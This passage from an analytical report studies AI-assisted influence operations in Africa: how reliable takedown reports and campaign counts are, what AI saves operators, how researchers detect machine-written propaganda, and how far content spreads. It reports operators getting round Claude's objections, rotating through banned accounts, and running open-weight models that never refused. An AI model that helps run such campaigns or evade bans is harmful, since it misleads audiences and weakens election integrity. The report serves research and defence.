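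The domestic view's objection to the distribution view is stronger. Both essays draw mainly on wealthy democracies with competitive media. Simon, Altay and Mercier say they cannot rule out larger effects elsewhere, and the 2025 essay leaves autocracies aside. In Mali the government has suspended major foreign broadcasters and many journalists censor themselves, so reliable news doesn't outnumber propaganda as it does in the 20-to-100 calculation. A government with its own television station also already has the audience that a foreign troll may struggle to find there.

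### Where they part

The disagreement comes down to four questions that evidence could settle, at least in part.

| Question | Threat view | Distribution view | Domestic view |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do takedown reports prove? | They show the careless minority, because skilled operators and users of open-weight models escape | They are a fair picture of ordinary campaigns, most of which nobody notices | They over-represent foreign sponsors and miss officials who post under their own names |
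| How much does AI lower total cost? | A lot, and more as agents take over coordination, so smaller groups can join in | Little, because paying outlets, staff and account sellers costs more than writing | Savings matter little to governments that already have staff and state media |
| Has reach grown? | Yes, or it soon will, especially among connected people and through chatbots | No, except where operators own, control or pay for an outlet | Only where the content says what people already want to hear, whoever made it |
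| Has persuasion grown? | Yes, through tailored messages, long conversations and invented majorities | Hardly, because people resist persuasion from any source | It depends on grievances and trust, so it should vary more by audience than by tool |

Takedown reports matter most, because they supply most of the evidence on the other three questions. The low engagement that companies report strongly supports the distribution view if they catch a representative set of campaigns, but it is much weaker evidence if they catch mostly beginners and people who use American chatbots.

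The views also depend on the four answers to different degrees. Someone who holds the distribution view could accept that a chatbot is very persuasive in a long conversation and still doubt that a campaign would get many people to have one. Lower costs alone would do little to support the threat view, since cheap campaigns that nobody sees mostly just make work for investigators. Reach or persuasion would have to rise as well. The domestic view is a claim about differences between audiences, so average effects cannot refute it. It would be much weaker if the same AI-made message moved people with no grievance against France as much as people who had one.

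A few harms in the African cases, such as the death threat to the Ugandan activist and the testimony written for the UN Human Rights Council, fall outside all four questions because they did not need a large audience.

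## What takedown reports can show, and what takedowns achieve

Whether takedown reports describe a fair sample of campaigns depends on what investigators can see, which differs between social networks, AI companies, researchers and journalists.

### What each investigator sees

| Investigator | What they can see | Where their view ends | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media company | Accounts, logins, devices, advertising payments, followers | The client behind a hired firm, and activity on other platforms | Facebook traced fake pages to New Waves in Cairo but named no client |
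| AI company | Prompts, drafts and the files that users upload | Whatever happens after publication, and any model it does not host | Anthropic read the Bangui operator's instructions |
| Outside researcher | Public posts, websites, domain records | Logins, payments and private groups | Graphika found 44 invented reporters and experts |
| Journalist with leaked files | Budgets, contracts, names of staff | Work that nobody wrote down, and boasts that staff invented | Forbidden Stories and its partners studied Politology's accounts |

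The best-documented cases combine several kinds of evidence. In Bangui, All Eyes on Wagner gave Anthropic a tip, Anthropic's records showed what the operator had asked Claude to do, and Politology's budgets showed who was paying for the radio station. Only Anthropic's records revealed that Claude was scoring the journalists, and without the budgets the operator might have seemed to be a Russian enthusiast acting independently.

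Anthropic warns that the cases it publishes aren't typical misuse. It chose the most notable and novel of those it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including nine influence operations, so readers can't tell from them how common such operations are. Most of the operations drew little engagement, but it is hard to generalise from that because a campaign can be notable for its methods, whatever its reach.

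AI companies are also reporting on their own products, so they have an interest in looking vigilant, and outsiders cannot check the prompts they describe. Anthropic does publish the addresses of fake sites and the names of accounts, so others can check that part of its findings. It also describes occasions when users got round Claude's objections, which it would probably have left out if it only wanted good publicity. The larger problem is that the companies' reports mostly leave out operators who used models other than Claude or ChatGPT.

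### How investigators name a sponsor

Attributing an operation usually requires separate evidence for each link, from an account to a person, from the person to a firm, from the firm to a client, and perhaps from the client to an official who gave an order.

Technical evidence is better at identifying who runs an operation than who commissioned it. LKM Company's 70 news sites looked independent, but the operators had registered them from France within ten weeks and ran them all from a single software installation. That let Anthropic tie the sites to one account. The customer remains unknown.

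Operators also reveal who they are in their prompts. Anthropic describes Iranian users who tried to hide by using virtual private networks and foreign phone numbers, but told Claude where they were, which institution employed them and what their jobs were. Their documents also had the institution's name in the footer. People rarely disclose this much in public posts, so prompts can be better evidence of identity than what researchers find on Facebook.

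The timing of posts can show that accounts work together, but not for whom. The Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *Documented Disinformation Campaigns in Africa* (2022) describes a set of pro-Russian Facebook pages in the Sahel with 140,000 followers. Before Mali's 2020 coup and again before Wagner's arrival, a third of the posts went up within 60 seconds of one another, which is hard to explain by coincidence. The centre could identify the operators only as groups claiming to be charities, non-profits and community pages.

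The content of posts is the weakest evidence of who sponsored them. In 2022 hackers broke into the social media accounts of Nigerian journalists and other users through Buffer, a service for scheduling posts, and used 618 accounts to publish 766 messages supporting Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The same list gives the sponsor as "undetermined (pro-Russia)", which seems right, since either a Russian agency or a sympathiser with some technical skill could have done it.

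Reports often attach a confidence level to these judgements. The terms come from intelligence work and describe the quality of the evidence. High confidence normally means that several reliable, independent sources agree, while low confidence means that the evidence is thin or has other plausible explanations. A high-confidence judgement can still be wrong, and companies have no common standard for using the terms. The level applies only to the claim it accompanies, so Graphika's high confidence that 38 of the personas it examined are fabricated does not cover who fabricated them.

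### Counting 189 campaigns

The most quoted number in this field is the Africa Center for Strategic Studies' March 2024 count of 189 campaigns, nearly 60% of them sponsored by foreign states. The campaigns targeted 39 countries. The centre called Russia's 80 campaigns "nearly 40 percent" of the total, though 80 out of 189 is 42%. When the German broadcaster DW reported the count, it noted that the centre is a US military institution. *Russian networks and Israeli contractors spread disinformation across Africa* (YAC News, 2026) still built on the count in November 2026.

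The centre described 189 campaigns as nearly four times the number it had reported in 2022. That earlier number is unclear. Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *Mapping Disinformation in Africa* (2022) mentions "more than 50" campaigns, at least 16 of them Russian, but the accompanying list has only 23 entries. DFRLab took the two together to mean 23 campaigns, 16 of them Russian, which would make Russia responsible for about 70%.

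The figures fit together if the centre counted a campaign once for every country it named. The Israeli firm Archimedes Group, for example, has one entry that names ten countries, so it would count as ten campaigns. Counted that way, the 23 entries become 57 campaigns, and the six entries that name a Russian sponsor become exactly 16. Russia's share would then be about 28% of campaigns, or 26% of entries, and DFRLab's 70% would come from dividing the 16 Russian campaigns by the 23 entries.

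It is easy to mix units when comparing actors. *Mapping Disinformation in Africa*, a set of slides by the centre's researcher Mark Duerksen, does this on one page. It counts the countries targeted by Russia (18), the campaigns run by domestic actors (14), and a single Chinese campaign in at least 27 countries. China ranks ahead of Russia by countries but last by campaigns.

The centre may also have changed how it counts campaigns by 2024. Its five regional totals and a separate group of 23 "trans-African" campaigns add up to exactly 189, so it apparently now counts an operation covering the whole continent once. As far as one can reconstruct the 2022 method, it would have counted the same operation several times. If so, the fourfold rise understates the increase in documented campaigns.

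But documented campaigns are only the ones somebody found. Tessa Knight, a DFRLab researcher, told the Africa Center for Strategic Studies that she had never investigated an online space in Africa without finding disinformation. If that is typical, the count depends heavily on how many people are searching. DFRLab alone found nine of the 23 entries on the 2022 list. By 2024, the Africa Center was drawing on more than 30 African research, media and fact-checking organisations, according to the podcast page *disinformation campaigns on the african continent*.

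The total is also cumulative, so it can't fall. The 2022 list goes back to 2014, and the 2024 edition mentions Russian campaigns that began in 2018. Some of the roughly 130 campaigns added in those two years may have started long before anybody noticed them. China Global South Project's *New Research Tracks Chinese, Russian Disinformation Campaigns in Africa* (2024) nevertheless presented all 189 as the work of Chinese and Russian entities in a single year.

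DFRLab was unsure whether an earlier rise reflected more campaigns or more scrutiny, and the 2024 figures do not settle the question. Russia's campaigns rose fivefold, from 16 to 80, while everyone else's rose less than threefold, from about 41 to 109. More searching overall would raise all sponsors' totals alike, so the difference could mean that Russia expanded its activity or that researchers looked harder for Russian campaigns after the invasion of Ukraine. Both are very likely true, but how much each contributed is unknown. Niger's coup and Sudan's war certainly produced new campaigns in 2023, and Politology's accounts show a large and active budget the following year.

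Selection affects the centre's other findings too. It reports that countries in conflict face a median of five campaigns and concludes that disinformation and instability are connected. They probably are, but Knight said she deliberately looks for campaigns before elections and around conflicts, so researchers may find more of them in war zones partly because they spend more time looking there.

The 2022 list also has no French operation, although Facebook had removed one in the Central African Republic in December 2020. *Disinformation tactics in Africa*, published by the Institute for Security Studies, a South African think-tank, does mention it, and judges that Western actors have sometimes done similar damage on a smaller scale. One missing entry hardly changes the total, and the centre did list a British public relations firm. But the omission is awkward because the centre is an American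 military institution, and it is a reason not to treat the list as a complete ranking of sponsors.

### A newer count, mostly of Europe

The Africa Center for Strategic Studies has continued to study single countries, as in *The Raging Information Battle in Nigeria* (Duerksen, 2026), but its topic page, *Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference (FIMI)*, lists no continent-wide count after March 2024.

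The newest official figures are in EEAS (2026), the fourth threat report from the European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service. It recorded 540 incidents worldwide in 2025. The service defines a campaign as a coherent set of incidents with one objective, so the 540 incidents cannot be compared with the 189 campaigns. Côte d'Ivoire, which held a presidential election that October, was the only African country among the 15 most targeted, with 13 incidents. Ukraine had 112 and France 107.

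The service's findings do not show that Africa has few influence operations. The service does not monitor every region or language, and it says its sample is neither exhaustive nor representative. It found 88% of the material on X, partly because data from X are easier to get, but it notes that operations against African countries often use Facebook groups and pages. A monitor that works mainly from X will miss much of this activity.

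EEAS is more cautious than the Africa Center about naming sponsors. It attributed 29% of incidents to Russia and 6% to China and left 65% unattributed, though these showed signs of coordination with Russian or Chinese networks. It also found AI in 147 incidents, or 27%, up from 41 the year before. Some of this increase, too, may come from analysts becoming better at spotting AI or more interested in it.

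### What goes unseen

Some of the gaps exist because investigators cannot easily see the activity. Kenya's paid influencers received their instructions on WhatsApp and were paid through M-Pesa, a mobile money service. According to the centre's 2022 list, this was meant to avoid detection. Some owners of verified accounts rented them out, so the messages came from real accounts with real histories.

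Other campaigns get past moderators through wordplay, as pro-Wagner posts in Mali did in 2021 by using puns. A moderator who grew up in Bamako might have caught them, but the Africa Center for Strategic Studies complains that the platforms have given Africa low priority. It cites Facebook's refusal to remove networks in the Sahel that, in its view, had all the hallmarks of Russian disinformation. Facebook may have wanted proof of fake accounts or a hidden operator, since removing networks for resembling earlier campaigns would also remove sincere admirers of Russia. Whatever the reason, takedown reports leave out networks that a company decides not to remove.

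Some of the ghost reporters that Graphika exposed in August 2026 had been appearing in African media since 2021, so a researcher counting campaigns in 2023 would have missed them.

Outside researchers also have less data and institutional support than they did before 2023. Twitter ended free access to its data that year, and in August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that showed researchers how public Facebook posts spread. Stanford University wound down most of the Stanford Internet Observatory in 2024, whose team had produced much of what is known about African networks between 2019 and 2022. The US State Department's Global Engagement Center, which tracked foreign propaganda, closed that December when Congress let its mandate lapse. If fewer campaigns are exposed in the next few years, lost research capacity will be one of the first explanations to consider.

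When operators use open-weight models, the only evidence left is the text.

### How researchers show that a machine wrote something

The most obvious evidence of AI use is an operator's mistake, such as the ChatGPT replies that the pro-Kagame accounts posted in Rwanda. In *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) looked for such mistakes systematically. They collected 2,646 French articles from 84 fake news sites belonging to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian operation aimed at France, and compared them with 2,385 articles by journalists from the same period.

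They used a second model to search the articles for traces of instructions, and it found some on 50 of the 84 sites. 81 articles included the role given to the model that wrote them, typically an expert with over 30 years' experience. Another 42 had stray English in French text, and 115 ended with the writing model's comments on its own output. One published article included a ten-point checklist in which the model had marked each instruction as completed, including condemning President Macron and writing positively about Putin.

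Those 238 articles are only 9% of the collection, so Icard and colleagues also looked at repetition. In nearly 10% of the propaganda articles, more than half the sentences also appeared in another article, compared with 2.5% of the journalists' articles. The propaganda articles also quoted people about a third as often. Repetition and thin sourcing match the checklist's instructions to the model, but they don't prove that AI was used, since human writers also reuse text.

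The last test is meant to identify the model that wrote the articles. It relies on the observation that a model asked to rewrite a text changes less of it if a model wrote the original, presumably because the wording already resembles its own. The researchers had seven models rewrite the articles and measured how many characters each one changed. The results supported an earlier attribution to Llama 3, an open-weight family from Meta, and suggested that models from the French company Mistral were also involved.

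This detection method lets outside investigators study campaigns that no AI company can see. However, it worked on thousands of articles in French, a language that models handle well, and is unlikely to be as accurate on 40 Facebook comments in Bambara or Amharic. Other kinds of detector can fail when the text comes from an unfamiliar model, has been edited, or is in a different language. A watermark, a hidden pattern that a model adds as it writes, would be more reliable, but it requires the cooperation of whoever runs the model.

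### What happens after a removal

An operator loses its followers when a platform removes its pages, but it often starts again. Prigozhin's two main news pages for the Central African Republic together had about 3,500 followers when Facebook removed them in 2019. Fourteen months later, with an election approaching, a single page in the network that replaced them had 50,000. GPCI, the Togolese consultancy, also came back after Facebook removed its earlier network in 2021.

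An AI company's ban sets an operator back less than a social media takedown does, because the operator loses no followers and a new subscription is cheap. Anthropic found that one man in Bangladesh, who ran fake news for an opposition party, had rotated through 29 Claude accounts, and it expects him to try again. Operators who keep their instructions in files could paste them into another company's model the same day. The Kenyan whose case began with a tip from OpenAI had probably already switched companies in this way.

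Bans may still change how operators work. The French agency VIGINUM dated the sharp drop in AI-made pictures from the "Stop News" operation to when Meta and OpenAI published reports on it. The operation continued, but it then had to use several companies' tools, which is inconvenient and gives investigators more chances to detect it.

Banning an AI account does not take a radio station off the air. Radio Lengo Songo was broadcasting years before its stories came from Claude, and Politology could go back to paying people like Ephrem Yalike to write them.

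Account removals can even help the people they are meant to stop. In Tanzania in 2021, 268 pro-government accounts, some of which had earlier posed as Russians, targeted opposition and civil society leaders on Twitter by copying their posts onto fake web pages and complaining to Twitter that the leaders had breached copyright. According to the Africa Center for Strategic Studies, Twitter removed at least two of the targeted accounts. In Uganda, the government responded to Facebook's removal of its supporters' accounts by blocking social media for everyone.

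### Sanctions, trials and bad publicity

Sanctions target people and money instead of accounts. The EU put Radio Lengo Songo on its sanctions list in February 2023, and three years later the station was airing AI-written stories. In December 2024 the EU listed African Initiative, its head Artem Kureyev, GPCI and Harouna Douamba. In June 2025, VIGINUM still described African Initiative as the main vehicle of Russian disinformation in Africa.

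An EU listing freezes assets in Europe, bars travel there and forbids Europeans to do business with the target. A station in Bangui whose owners pay in cash has few assets to freeze. Sanctions should hurt more where an operation depends on European banks, web hosts or advertising firms. The EEAS proposes to concentrate on such intermediaries and service providers, in what it calls a deterrence playbook. The plan is sensible but has not yet been carried out. Russia's budget for state-controlled media was due to rise 7% in 2026, to 146.3 billion roubles (about €1.56 billion), which suggests that Moscow considers the effort worth funding.

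Publicity has worked best against firms with a reputation to lose. From 2016 the British public relations company Bell Pottinger worked for the Gupta brothers, businessmen accused of massive corruption in South Africa. The campaign used about 100 fake Twitter accounts and 220,000 tweets to stir up racial anger and distract attention from the brothers. When this came out, other clients left, and the company collapsed in 2017. Politology has no respectable clients to lose, and it already knew what its staff did. Journalists exposed the staff by publishing their names, which presumably makes it harder for them to travel.

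Arrest is a more serious risk for operatives on the ground. Angola took legal action against the two Russians it detained in 2025 instead of only expelling them. *Angola's Russia case signals a new phase of information warfare in Africa* (Muzengeza, 2026) calls this a pivotal shift in how African states respond. One case is weak evidence of such a shift, and legal action depends on a government that regards the operatives as enemies. The government of the Central African Republic, whose president the Russians guard and praise, is unlikely to do the same.

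### The data that would settle it

To tell whether campaigns are becoming more common or are just being searched for more, researchers would have to search the same way every time. They could pick elections at random, including uneventful ones in peaceful countries, search each one for the same number of hours and in the same number of languages, and repeat this every two years. Finding more campaigns with the same effort would mean that campaigns had increased.

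Investigators could also estimate how many campaigns they miss, using a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose two teams separately investigate one election. The first finds 20 campaigns, the second finds 15, and ten are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's campaigns, so its 15 are probably about half of all the campaigns, which makes the total about 30. Together the teams found 25, so they probably missed about five. This only works if the teams don't share tips, but investigators now routinely do. The estimate would also be too low, because both teams would probably miss a campaign confined to WhatsApp.

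AI companies could publish data on all the influence operations they ban, not only the notable cases. The data could include the number of accounts banned, the countries and languages involved, and whether each case began with the company's own detection or an outside tip. A high share of tips would suggest that the companies' systems miss a lot. These figures would not show how many operators use open-weight models, but repeating the tests of Icard and colleagues on African news sites would give a rough idea.

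Information is missing about what happened after the removals. Somebody would have to check after six months and again after a year whether the operators had returned, and how many followers they had. Social media companies are in the best position to do this, and they could let outsiders check the work, as they have before. Twitter gave the Tanzanian accounts to the Stanford Internet Observatory in 2021, and Facebook had earlier given it the French and Russian accounts in Bangui.

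## How much AI lowers the cost of a campaign

Takedown reports usually disclose little about a network's costs beyond its advertising spending, so other evidence has to come from leaked financial records, interviews and experiments. A campaign pays for content (articles, comments, scripts, pictures and translations). It also pays for social media accounts, advertising, influencers, broadcast time, local agents and events, which a text model does not supply.

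AI has made content almost free to produce. Politology's coordinator in Bangui paid a little over €20 a month each for Claude and ChatGPT in 2026, whereas the network had budgeted nearly $100,000 for the Central African Republic in May 2024. An operator's overall savings depend on how much of its budget previously went to content.

### The arithmetic

Suppose content takes a share *s* of the budget and AI makes it *k* times cheaper. The other costs, 1 − *s*, stay the same, and the content bill shrinks to *s*/*k*. As a fraction of the old total, the new total is

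1 − *s* + *s*/*k* = 1 − *s*(1 − 1/*k*)

If AI cuts the cost of producing content by 90%, a campaign that spent 20% of its budget on content still costs 82% as much as before, while one that spent 70% costs 37% as much.

| Content's share of the old budget | Content twice as cheap | Ten times as cheap | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% remains | 82% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 55% | 50% |
| 70% | 65% | 37% | 30% |

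Computer scientists call the same arithmetic Amdahl's law. Speeding up one part of a program can save no more time than that part took. Once content is ten times cheaper, further improvement in the models hardly lowers the total cost of a campaign.

AI can also lower the cost of work other than producing content, such as the staff contracts Claude drafted in Bangui. If content takes 20% of a budget and becomes ten times cheaper, and office work takes another 30% and becomes twice as cheap, the campaign costs 67% of what it did before. An operator may instead keep the same budget and place more articles. If every article needs its own placement fee, the operator can place 1.2 times as many when content's share of the budget, *s*, is 0.2, and 2.7 times as many when *s* is 0.7.

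### Trying it on real budgets

Politology's leaked files contain the most complete real budget, which shows spending of almost 660 million roubles from January to October 2024. All Eyes On Wagner's *A new chef in the kitchen* (2026) converts that to $7.2 million, and IStories' *The Central African Republic Supports Trump* (2026) to $8.6 million. The lower figure implies a rate of about 92 roubles to the dollar, roughly the 2024 average, and the higher one about 77, close to the rate when both articles came out. The lower figure is therefore the better guide to what the money bought.

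About two-thirds of the spending went to "political science", and the rest to media. Peruchon and colleagues found that paying for publication often cost more than $300,000 a month, which would put the media share nearer 40% in those months. None of the published figures separate the cost of writing, so one can only try plausible values for its share of the total, *s*.

In August 2024, the average placed item cost about $660. If writing it cost another $50, the fee Ephrem Yalike earned per article, writing would make up 7% of the total. Making the writing ten times cheaper would then cut the total by 6%, or by 21% if writing cost $200, because most of the money goes to the outlet in both cases.

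In Bangui the proportions may have been reversed. Journalists received about €15 for getting one of Yalike's stories into a newspaper. If a story ran in one paper, his fee was about three-quarters of the total cost, and cutting that fee to a tenth would reduce the total to roughly a third. If the story ran in five papers, the same cut would reduce the total to about two-thirds. These figures overstate the saving somewhat, because Yalike's fee also covered collecting the press and taking stories to editors. Still, AI probably saves the largest share of the cost where placement is cheapest.

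Pulse Live Kenya, one of the outlets on Politology's list, told the investigators that the articles were commercial posts which it had labelled as paid content. It said it can't always tell who is ultimately paying when an agency places such posts. The fee bought space on a site that already had readers, and using AI to draft the articles more cheaply does not lower that fee.

Counts of the placements differ. Africa Confidential's *How Moscow wages social media war* (2026) reports 700 stories in some 35 outlets, at $250 to $700 each, over the first nine months of 2024. Those stories would have cost between $175,000 and $490,000, which is at most about six weeks of spending on placements at the August rate. But the August total of 516 items included posts and videos as well as articles, and covered Latin America. Either much of the media money went on posts, videos and Latin American placements,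 or the count of 700 is incomplete.

The political work included events and merchandise that no AI model can produce. In February 2024 the network spent about $57,000 on several events in the Central African Republic, according to IStories. At one, fifty motorcyclists with signs supporting Donald Trump rode through Bangui to protest outside the US embassy. In South Africa, the network ordered racist mugs for the birthday of the leader of the Democratic Alliance, an opposition party, to reinforce the party's image as the "white party".

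Politology could save most on staff, since it had 34 analysts and a translation desk. The published files do not give their pay. In December 2025 at least 52 people were still working from the Russian office, according to internal documents seen by All Eyes on Wagner. Nobody has published a count for the same office in 2024, so this figure does not rule out savings from AI.

Content's share of the cost is also unknown for the African projects that a ChatGPT user drew up for Rybar, the Russian network of Telegram channels. OpenAI found that the most ambitious project was priced at up to $600,000 a year. If AI cut the cost of content to a tenth, the project would cost at most $492,000 if content made up 20% of the original price, and at most $222,000 if it made up 70%. But the user was already working with ChatGPT, so the $600,000 may already include the saving. It may also include a large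 profit margin for the seller.

Older staffing figures suggest that writing was never most of the work. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports that 400 people at Russia's Internet Research Agency produced almost 1,000 pieces a week for the United States at the campaign's height in 2016. That is about two and a half pieces per person, which would hardly have filled a week, so many of the staff must have been running the campaign's 470 pages, accounts and groups or doing other work. According to OpenAI, the Chinese operation against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi was part of a larger effort that ran its own AI models and still employed at least hundreds of people.

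### One site before and after AI

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) provides the best measurement of AI's effect on a real influence operation. It examines DC Weekly, a website with invented journalists that posed as an American news outlet and belonged to a Russian operation. The site helped spread a false story, repeated by members of the US Congress, that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. The wider operation also used media in West Africa and Egypt, but DC Weekly was for American readers.

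Until 20 September 2023 the site copied articles, mostly from the right-wing American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state outlet RT, and replaced their names with its own. After that date it published articles with new wording, but the facts, quotations and pictures still matched articles published elsewhere the same day. One article from the first day of this change included a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 model had generated it. The researchers could therefore compare the site before and after the change, using 22,889 articles published between April and November 2023.

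Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level after the site switched to AI. Because the site had slowed down in the two months before the switch, Wack and colleagues used the busier period before the slowdown as their baseline, which makes the estimate more conservative. They could not rule out that other changes at the same time, such as new staff or more money, contributed to the increase. The operators also used AI to choose stories, since some articles accidentally included a model's score for the original's importance.

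Individual articles also came to mix more topics. The researchers used a statistical model to sort the site's vocabulary into 28 topics, then measured how evenly each article was spread across them. The average score rose from 0.29 to 0.45, and it rose whatever number of topics they chose. This does not show that the site as a whole covered more topics. A separate test found much more about guns and crime in October than in June, even after allowing for the wars in Ukraine and Israel. AI had let the operators take stories from Fox News and Russian state media, translate them where necessary and add the slant they wanted. The researchers say the new mix of topics may have been accidental.

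A survey experiment with 880 American adults tested the articles' quality. It used ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the switch and ten from after it, and asked people how far they agreed with an article's main claim and how credible they found the website. In both sets, people who had read an article agreed with its claim more than people who had not. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Credibility was practically the same, differing by 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1.

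The site published more without readers trusting it less, which is evidence that AI makes an operation more productive but weaker evidence about cost. The researchers say they do not know what the content cost to produce. The older articles were stolen, and copying an article is already cheap. AI let the site publish text that a search engine would not match to its source, and gave it a wider choice of sources. If the same staff on the same pay produced 2.4 times as much, each article cost about 42% as much as before. For the same output, an operation's total budget would then fall to 88% of its original size if content made up 20% of it, and to 59% if content made up 70%.

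Neither the site nor the respondents were African, and the articles were in English. An operator in Bamako or Bangui would work with different sources, wages and languages.

### What creators say they save

*Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 72 people in Taiwan and India around the two countries' 2024 elections. The interviewees in Taiwan were people who work against manipulation, such as fact-checkers, journalists and officials. Those in India also included influencers, political consultants and advertisers who make the content. The paper has no figures for money or hours saved, but the creators described specific ways AI helped them.

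One benefit of generative AI was varied wording, as in the pro-Kagame network. An Indian influencer said that ChatGPT produces more different wordings than a person hired to write captions would. This variety probably saves money outside the content budget, because platforms should take longer to remove accounts that look less like spam.

Creators also used AI to make videos where they would once have used a written message or still picture, and to work in languages they do not speak. Ritwick Shrivastav, a political consultant from northern India, said his local staff used ChatGPT on their phones to translate what people were saying into English. The English was "broken" but clear enough, and he could now take work anywhere in the country. For a Russian or Emirati operator in an African country with dozens of languages, AI translation could save more than AI writing does.

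People in India still paid others to post the material because that labour is cheap there. Campaigns also hired influencers and paid content farms to get round the platforms' limits. Daepp and colleagues call this a "grey market for distribution". Quality in that market varies. One woman who hired an operation to comment on her behalf discovered that the same accounts had earlier posted for the party she opposed.

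Personal risk, rather than cost, sometimes held creators back. Indian fact-checkers saw use of ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning service, drop when the company introduced a fee of $1 a month. Daepp and colleagues attributed the drop to the payment details, which tied each user to a real identity. Influencers with a reputation to protect also worried about defamation suits and lost clients, but such risks matter less to a foreign state.

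Cheaper content may also bring in new sellers of influence campaigns. C. Shawn Eib of Alethea, a firm that detects disinformation, said in Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) that generative AI has made entry cheap enough for many more firms to offer such services. LKM Company's thousands of articles in about 20 languages suggest that a firm that once needed writers in several languages can now start with one or two people. If Eib is right, cheaper content will lead to more campaigns, even if each one costs nearly as much as before.

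### Small models on ordinary hardware

An operator who does not want an AI company reading the prompts can use an open-weight model. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (Olejnik, 2025) tested whether models small enough to run on a good personal computer could write political replies in a consistent voice. Four models produced 11,520 short replies in English, in the voices of eight invented people ranging from far left to far right. None of the replies was a refusal.

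The models averaged between 4.1 and 4.4 on a five-point scale for how well their replies matched the invented characters' style, tone and politics. When far-left and far-right characters had to answer a counter-argument, the share of their replies that counted as extreme rose from between 42% and 64%, depending on the model, to between 69% and 85%. The models were bad at keeping to length, and at most a quarter of their direct replies came within 20% of the 300-character target.

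Another model scored the replies, without any human readers. It was a version of one of the four models under test, but it gave that model's replies the lowest marks for matching the character, so the scoring does not seem to have been biased in that model's favour. Olejnik did not measure cost or persuasion. Schroeder and colleagues, who include Olejnik, say that such experiments show political content can be produced cheaply but do "not establish the cost of a complete influence campaign". A campaign also needs followers, which a free model on a laptop does not provide.

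### Hausa, Swahili, Amharic, Bambara and Sango

All these measurements concern English, a language in which models do well. Schroeder and colleagues cite evaluations that found large and uneven gaps between English and African languages in classifying text, reasoning, general knowledge and writing. They attribute the gaps to a shortage of training data, poor coverage of some scripts and weak testing. Models also tend to be less efficient at breaking text into short pieces, called tokens, in languages that were rare in their training.

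These evaluations do not show how well the models of late 2026 write the five languages. Schroeder and colleagues give no scores for any of them, and AfroBench, one of the main benchmarks they cite, dates from 2025. Models have improved a great deal since. They probably write Swahili and Hausa, which have tens of millions of speakers and a lot of text online, better than Bambara or Sango, the national language of the Central African Republic, both of which have much less text to learn from. Amharic has many speakers but uses its own script.

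A model can write grammatical Amharic and still get a regional insult or a reference to an old battle wrong, and a listener would notice. If a local speaker has to rewrite every draft, the cost of content might fall only to half instead of a tenth, and a campaign that spent 20% of its budget on content would still cost 90% as much as before. But an operator may not need the model to write in the local language. A presenter can work from a French script and speak Sango on air, and the station was already paying the presenter.

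No published case clearly shows an operation using a model to write in any of the five languages. The documented text campaigns relied mainly on English and French. Operators may prefer the languages of newspapers and officials, or models may not yet be good enough in the others. It's also possible that few investigators have looked for campaigns in other languages. Graphika, for example, searched only in English and French.

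### The figures that are missing

The most useful evidence would be Politology's accounts from 2026, with the same headings as the first set. If AI had cut costs substantially, they should list fewer writers, translators and analysts for the same number of campaigns. If they listed the same staff and fees per article but more articles, the network would have used AI to expand. The published figures are not enough to estimate *s*, but pay for each desk would be.

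Price lists from influence-for-hire firms would help test Eib's claim. Competition should push prices down if content was a large part of the cost, but prices should change little if clients mainly pay for accounts and outlets. Because firms may keep the savings as profit, researchers would also need to count how many firms are selling these services.

Researchers could repeat the DC Weekly study on African sites. Some of the websites where Graphika found invented reporters were already publishing under those names before ChatGPT existed, and may have later switched to AI at a date that can be identified from the text. To estimate the savings, researchers would need both article counts and some record of who worked at the sites.

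A fairly small experiment could measure how much work AI saves in each language. Researchers could time experienced radio writers in Kano, Dar es Salaam, Addis Ababa, Bamako and Bangui as they prepared ordinary news scripts, half from scratch and half by correcting a model's drafts. Other native speakers would then judge the scripts without knowing which ones had started as AI drafts. If correcting a Sango draft took as long as writing one, AI would have saved the Bangui station nothing on its Sango scripts.

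## Whether AI content has reached more people

Anthropic and OpenAI rate the influence operations they catch on the Breakout Scale, which sorts them by how far a message spreads from where the operators first placed it. Seven of the rated operations were connected to Africa.

| Operation | Category | Where the content appeared | Audience figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politology in Bangui | Four | Radio Lengo Songo, Telegram channels, other local outlets | None published |
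| No Bell | Four, low end | African news sites, Facebook pages | One page had about 3,000 followers, three others almost none |
| Fish Food | Three, top end | Rybar's own channels, and X and Telegram accounts with no declared link to it | Rybar's main Telegram channel had 1.4 million subscribers |
| Emirati operation | Three | About 300 fake influencer accounts | None published |
| LKM Company | Two | About 70 invented news sites and matching X accounts | Little engagement with 8,913 articles |
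| Stop News | Two | TikTok and YouTube | 1,900 TikTok followers, and 5,100 views per YouTube video on average |
| Kenyan marketer | One | Fake accounts and local influencers on one platform | No spread beyond them |

All these operators had a model that could write fluent copy, but their ratings range from One to Four. Those near the top mostly used existing audiences. Politology already had a radio station in Bangui. No Bell reached readers through newspapers such as South Africa's *Sunday Independent*, while its own Facebook pages, which had to build an audience, attracted almost no readers.

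LKM built its sites, reporters and X accounts from scratch. Anthropic says it stopped LKM before the firm could build a real audience. But LKM registered the sites in mid-2025, and the cases in Anthropic's report date from December 2025 or later, so the sites had several months to find readers.

The ratings are only a rough guide to reach. Anthropic put the Emirati operation in Category Three because it ran on several platforms, but under Nimmo's definition that alone qualifies only for Category Two. Category Three requires the message to reach new communities on those platforms. The scale also ranks operations by the kinds of media that carry their message, not by how many people see it. No Bell ranks above Fish Food because real news sites published its articles, although one Fish Food tweet got about 50 times as many views as No Bell's largest known Facebook page had followers. Fish Food's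 rating is also little evidence of reach in Africa because, as far as OpenAI could tell, its African projects never got beyond sales documents.

### Seven tweets from one prompt

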